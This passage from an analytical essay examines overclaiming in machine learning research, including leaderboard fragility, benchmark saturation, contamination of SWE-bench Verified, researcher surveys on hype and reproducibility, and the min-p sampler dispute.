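| HELM MMLU | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Forecasting, absolute error | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| Forecasting, squared error | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Across all ten leaderboards, slightly more than half of the comparisons were fragile. The share was below half on both text leaderboards. On HELM MMLU, it was 53% among the top ten models, where developers are most likely to claim a record, but 20% among the top 60, because many of those pairs have scores that are far apart. The two forecasting rows use the same models and data, but one squares the errors. This gives a few very bad forecasts more weight, so a single unusual dataset can decide the ranking.

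The stability test is strict because it removes the winner's best results instead of a random selection. If a model's leads across tasks follow a bell curve, it needs an effect size of about 0.35 to pass, compared with the 0.2 that Oh requires in the first test. The three tests also overlap, since uneven results count against a model in all of them. Oh checked whether the findings depend on the thresholds. Requiring the winner to win only half the tasks, instead of 60%, lowered the rate on HELM MMLU from 39% to 35%.

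One objection is that average scores are enough for practical decisions, since a company choosing one model for many kinds of work may reasonably want the best average, even if another model scores higher on more tasks. Oh accepts this but replies that an average doesn't justify a claim of general superiority. Someone who needs a chemistry tutor, for example, could choose the model with the best overall MMLU score and find it weak at chemistry.

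Another objection is that uneven results may come from varied tasks rather than weak evidence. If a benchmark combines coding with translation, one model may be better at coding and the other at translation. More data would then confirm the split instead of producing a clear winner. Oh acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish such a split from a lead that depends on a few lucky results. The fragility rate therefore measures how often the model with the best average lacks a broad and even lead, not how often the ranking is wrong.

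The disagreement is partly about what "state of the art" means. If it means the best average reported so far, the model at the top of a leaderboard qualifies. Oh argues that readers may also expect a large, consistent and stable lead, but did not ask readers how they understand the phrase. Oh also compared models on leaderboards without checking what their developers had claimed about them. The phrase is common. Oh separately counted its use in conference abstracts and found it in about 20% of 2025 papers at ACL, a language research conference, and 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. That count includes any use of the phrase, even when it doesn't describe the paper's own results.

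Oh's remedy would take very little work. Authors could write that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" and report its win rate, which they can calculate from scores they already have. Lipton and Steinhardt similarly ask researchers to choose words that match their evidence.

### Saturation

A benchmark becomes less useful when the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where a benchmark can't reliably separate the top models and their scores are near its ceiling. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied.

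They measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of test questions. If the gap is small compared with the standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or above.

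The saturation index depends heavily on α, which sets how much the size of the test counts. Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth-best 0.88 on a test with 10,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats the 10,000 questions as 100. The standard error is then about 0.044, R is 0.45 and the index is about 0.82, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With α = 1, every question counts, so the standard error falls to 0.0044, R rises to 4.5 and the index is practically zero. By ordinary statistical standards, a test of that size easily separates the two models.

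Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate the analysis. Some discount for size is reasonable, since questions on the same test often resemble each other and 10,000 of them may contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. But they did not base the square root on measurements of how similar the questions are.

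The headline figure of nearly half therefore depends on a choice that could reasonably have been different. Counting the full test size can only lower a benchmark's index, so it can't increase the number of saturated benchmarks and may reduce it considerably. When Akhtar and colleagues tried α = 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for which benchmarks are more saturated than for how many are saturated.

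They also looked for causes. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the two most consistent predictors when they analysed several factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index is defined so that a larger test lowers it when the scores stay the same.

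Akhtar and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion about private test questions. Developers often keep questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and advise against relying on secrecy alone, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from about two to about one, and the sample is too small to detect that difference.

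If a test is valid and the top models all score near 100%, a high index may mean that they have mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is then a sign of progress. But the index can also be high when every model does badly, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Scores of 0.20 and 0.18 on the same 10,000 questions would give an index of about 0.88. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that such a test may become useful again when better models arrive.

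### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Scores can also level off because the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model must change the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

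That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

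The audited problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, had earlier estimated an error rate well below that, at 5–10%. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time.

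Some models seem to have seen benchmark problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the project's later release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original solution or exact wording from the description for some problems.

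OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming. There is strong evidence that the scores had become hard to interpret, because faulty tests lower them and memorised solutions raise them. The evidence is weaker on how much of the recent improvement came from memorisation, because OpenAI gave examples of memorised problems but didn't estimate how many points they added.

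A solution can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written solutions that had passed, and found that many would not be accepted. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the problems. When Epoch AI upgraded this software in February 2026, along with the test environment and the limits on text length, models' scores rose significantly.

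OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

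## How far do researchers accept that hype distorts their field?

Two recent surveys show that many researchers are unhappy with how their field works. Neither included a question about whether papers overstate their results, so they are only indirect evidence about Lipton and Steinhardt's complaints.

### What researchers told the surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Rodney Brooks of MIT chaired the chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Of those who answered the chapter's questions, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. A total of 90% agreed that the mismatch hinders research, with 74% saying that hype drives the direction of research, 12% that theoretical work suffers and 4% that fewer students are interested in academic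 research.

Only 36% of the survey's 475 respondents, or about 170 people, answered this part, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected. If none of the others agreed, the share who think hype drives research would fall from 74% to about 27%. The question "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" also pushed people towards agreement, because it assumes that there is a mismatch and that it does harm. More people named a harm (90%) than had said there was a mismatch (79%), so some of them probably accepted the question's premise without agreeing with it.

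The survey was also about which topics researchers choose. Someone can believe that hype has pushed too many colleagues into language models and still think those colleagues report their results accurately. The most popular remedy, with 87% support, was to educate the public, the press and investors about the variety of AI research. The chapter is mainly about exaggerated public claims and whether peer-reviewed papers can help curb them, whereas Lipton and Steinhardt thought the papers contributed to the problem.

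A newer survey, *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), found similar worries in the neighbouring field of software engineering. One researcher complained in a written answer that "AI-slop" was crowding out more meaningful work. These complaints are also about attention, and they come from people who mostly study software, not machine learning.

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, asked about results more directly, surveying 149 researchers in 2022 and another 149 in 2024. About five in six worked on language processing and the rest on other kinds of machine learning. In 2024, 97% said that work in their field should be easy to recreate, but only 9% were happy with how the field handles this, while 58% were unhappy and 33% were unsure.

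In the 2024 group, 120 people had tried to recreate someone else's research in the previous five years. Only three always got broadly the same results, while 47 did so frequently, 56 sometimes and 14 rarely. The low count for "always" overstates the problem, because a single failure in ten attempts rules it out. Even among the 82 people who had tried to recreate their own work, only 23 always succeeded. More than 100 of the 120 also had trouble obtaining or running code and other materials, so many of the failures may be weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

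The share of respondents who were happy with the field's approach fell by 7.4 points between the surveys, from about 25 people to 14. The drop is about 1.9 times the standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Answers to the other questions about views and practices didn't change significantly either. Thomson and colleagues therefore had two outside annotators sort the answers under three broader questions. Answers showing that researchers attempt reproductions had become significantly more common, as had answers showing that they value reproductions, but there was no significant increase in answers showing that they make their own work easier to reproduce.

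The pooled results are weaker evidence than they look, because several answers from one person are not independent. Thomson and colleagues also suggest that falling satisfaction may reflect a better understanding of the problem. That may be right, but they could have read rising satisfaction as good news too. In both years, people who care about reproducibility were probably more likely to respond. This bias affects the trend less than the 97% and 9% figures, provided that it was about the same each year.

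Respondents' answers about their conduct are less encouraging than those about their values. In 2024, 81% said they always or frequently take steps to make their published work easy to recreate, but only 9% were happy with the field, so most respondents seem to think the problem lies with other people. The share who comment on reproducibility when reviewing papers had fallen by about 10 points, to 56%, although this drop was not significant.

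Researchers may also overstate how careful they are. Of the 108 who had run human evaluations, in which people judge a system's output, 65 said they run one whenever they report automatic scores. Thomson and colleagues compare this with a review of papers from ACL, the language research conference. The review found human evaluations in only 21 of the 115 papers that evaluated anything.

### A track for refutations

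Researchers who find a serious error in a published paper have few good ways to correct it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction to it. Critics can write a blog post or social media thread, but nobody reviews these and few later readers find them. A critique published in Distill, a small online journal, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

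They don't expect better reviewing to solve the problem. Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks to do the work, and NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. They propose that conferences review critiques separately, invite the original authors to take part, and link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns. These critiques would cover results that can be reproduced but don't support the conclusions drawn from them.

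One objection is that conferences already publish good critiques, such as Agarwal and colleagues' award-winning study of reinforcement learning. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticised, and sometimes connected to its authors. They admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and several of the disputes they list are their own.

Another objection is that the track could attract petty attacks or publish refutations that are themselves wrong. For example, critics of a defence against manipulated images had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Review and a right of reply would reduce this risk, and blog posts currently have neither.

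### The dispute over min-p

As a sample of what the track might publish, the group wrote a critique of *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a paper on text generation. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a sampler decides which words to keep before choosing one at random. The common top-p sampler keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%. *Turning Up the Heat* proposed min-p, which keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely word has a probability of 70%, the cut-off is 7%. If that word has a probability of only 10%, the cut-off drops to 1% and min-p keeps more words.

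Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than competing methods. ICLR accepted their paper for a talk in 2025, and only 17 submissions had higher review scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then examined the paper's evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

The paper described a human evaluation of min-p and top-p, but a third of the scores in the data were for another sampler. The critics compared min-p with each of the other two samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures, for a total of 12 comparisons. Five were significant at the usual 5% level. With 12 independent tests, there is a 46% chance that at least one looks significant by luck, so the critics applied a stricter standard, which only one comparison met.

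This undermines the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that min-p was no better. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and with 53 participants, a small real advantage could easily fail to meet the stricter standard. The critics write in their abstract that their reanalysis "demonstrates min-p did not outperform baseline samplers", which is a stronger claim than these data support.

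Their benchmark results are better evidence. They tested four samplers on 18 models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tried the same number of settings for each sampler. Min-p had no general advantage. When Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in the wrong format for most of the models, the critics repeated the tests, and min-p then outperformed the other samplers on two models.

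In another test, where a language model judged the writing, min-p was tuned about twice as much as top-p. The paper also reported the better of two scores for min-p (52.0%) and the worse of two for top-p (50.1%). Using the better score for both would only have reduced the gap from 1.9 points to 1.6, but the paper gave no margin of error for either.

The paper's adoption figures were wrong. It said that more than 54,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used min-p, but that number came from searching the site for "min-p". The senior reviewer who recommended the paper had cited min-p's wide adoption, and one reviewer called the 54,000 figure "very impressive".

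Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the figures, added the missing scores and ran a new human evaluation. In a blog post with the same title as the critique, Schaeffer (2025) credits them for this but objects that the changes came after peer review. Nguyen and colleagues still claim in their revised paper that min-p is superior, and they defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures on the grounds that users often choose a temperature and keep it. The table shows the revised paper's GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

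| Temperature | Top-p (% correct) | Min-p (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Much of the dispute is about how to read a table like this. Min-p loses far less accuracy at high temperatures, which matters to someone who needs one, perhaps for more surprising fiction. But someone who can choose any temperature would pick 0.7, where the two samplers are about equal. Nguyen and colleagues have good evidence that min-p works better at high temperatures, and the critics agree that it may sometimes help there. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that min-p is a better sampler in general.

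### Awareness without enforcement

No large machine learning conference seems to have adopted the track as proposed. NeurIPS published the proposal among its position papers in 2025, and its new reproducibility track is the closest thing so far. A rerun of the min-p benchmarks would fit the reproducibility track, and NeurIPS says it also welcomes studies that test whether a finding holds in new settings. An argument that a paper draws the wrong conclusion from correct results fits less easily, and the announcement describes no way to link a critique to the original paper.

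Oh, who measured how many leaderboard rankings are fragile, would not expect a voluntary track to be enough. Researchers have known for years that small differences in benchmark scores are unreliable, and a well-known paper recommended proper statistical tests in 2006. Oh argues that "awareness without enforcement changes nothing", because authors who make modest claims are at a disadvantage against those who make bold ones. Reviewers also routinely ask whether a method beats the state of the art, and conferences don't penalise claims that go beyond the evidence, so a single author who becomes more careful changes little.

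Oh wants conferences to add questions about whether a paper's claims match its evidence, modelled on CONSORT, a checklist in clinical medicine that requires authors to disclose how they ran a trial. Machine learning conferences already use checklists for reproducibility, but Thomson and colleagues note that nobody knows whether these lead to more reproducible work.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but "changes nothing" is too strong. More NeurIPS authors released code when the conference began to expect it without requiring it. Some leaderboards publish margins of error although they don't have to. Expectations seem to work when anyone can see whether an author has met them. It is much harder to tell at a glance whether an author tuned a baseline fairly or had good reason to write "superior".

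### The opposite error

Some researchers think criticism of hype can go too far. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that his colleagues often played down the abilities of language systems in reaction to hype. One of his examples was a 2017 study that fooled reading comprehension systems by adding a misleading sentence to the text. Researchers kept citing it as evidence about current systems after newer models were harder to fool. This is like comparing a new method with a weak baseline, except that the outdated system makes the field look worse.

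Bowman thought such claims were dangerous as well as inaccurate. If researchers say that systems don't work and the public can see that they do, people may stop listening to warnings about real harms, such as bias in software that screens job applicants. Society would also be less prepared for systems much more capable than those of 2022.

Pessimistic results can be inflated in the same way as optimistic ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues discuss a 2024 paper in *Nature* on "model collapse", which reported that models degrade when they train on text written by earlier models. In the experiments that led to such warnings, each new model trained only on the output of the one before. When researchers, including some of this group, trained models on a mix of real and generated data, they found little or no degradation. The original finding was correct for its setup, but developers are unlikely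 to discard all their human-written text.

Bowman's argument is compatible with Lipton and Steinhardt's, since all three researchers want claims to fit the evidence. It does conflict with the habit of assuming that the more sceptical reading of a result is the more rigorous one.

### Real progress and inflated papers

A different defence is that the field's success vindicates its habits. Lipton and Steinhardt encountered a version of it in 2018, when readers worried that stricter standards would slow research. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) criticises the focus on benchmarks but also sets out opposing views. Some people regard machine learning as a kind of engineering, where what counts is building systems that work. Others say that a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate than a special experiment, which researchers can unconsciously design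 to confirm the story they prefer.

This defence has become stronger as AI systems have improved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The result depends on whether the proof is correct, not on a baseline, a random seed or a scoring rule.

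Such progress can happen even if most papers are inflated. Suppose 100 papers each claim to improve models by two points, and only ten of the improvements are real. If developers test all 100 ideas and combine the ten that work, their models improve by 20 points. Researchers can also credit real progress to the wrong cause, such as a new design instead of better tuning, as Melis and colleagues found.

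The Erdős result also can't show which published methods deserve credit, or whether the field would have moved faster with fewer bad papers. Someone has to find the ten good ideas, and that takes time and effort. Schaeffer recalls that the critique of min-p began with a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on the method. The student concluded that researchers could make any sampler win by choosing which results to present. After Schaeffer published an earlier refutation in a different area, more than a dozen people wrote privately to say they had also failed to replicate the work. The field may well correct itself eventually, but until then many people, often students, repeat the same failed experiment without knowing about each other.

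Some sceptical conclusions are no longer tenable. A language model solved the unit distance problem, which nobody had solved before, so models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. Memorisation can still inflate a particular score, as it probably did on SWE-bench Verified. Noisy results from small models on a 30-question test in early 2025 also don't show that AI can't do serious mathematics, though the criticism of papers that relied on such tests is still valid.

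The AAAI survey is also dated. Its respondents compared the public's view of AI with the systems of early 2025 or before, and the chapter cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak in November 2024. Newer systems have far surpassed those the respondents were judging, so the 79% who saw a mismatch doesn't show whether people overrate AI today.
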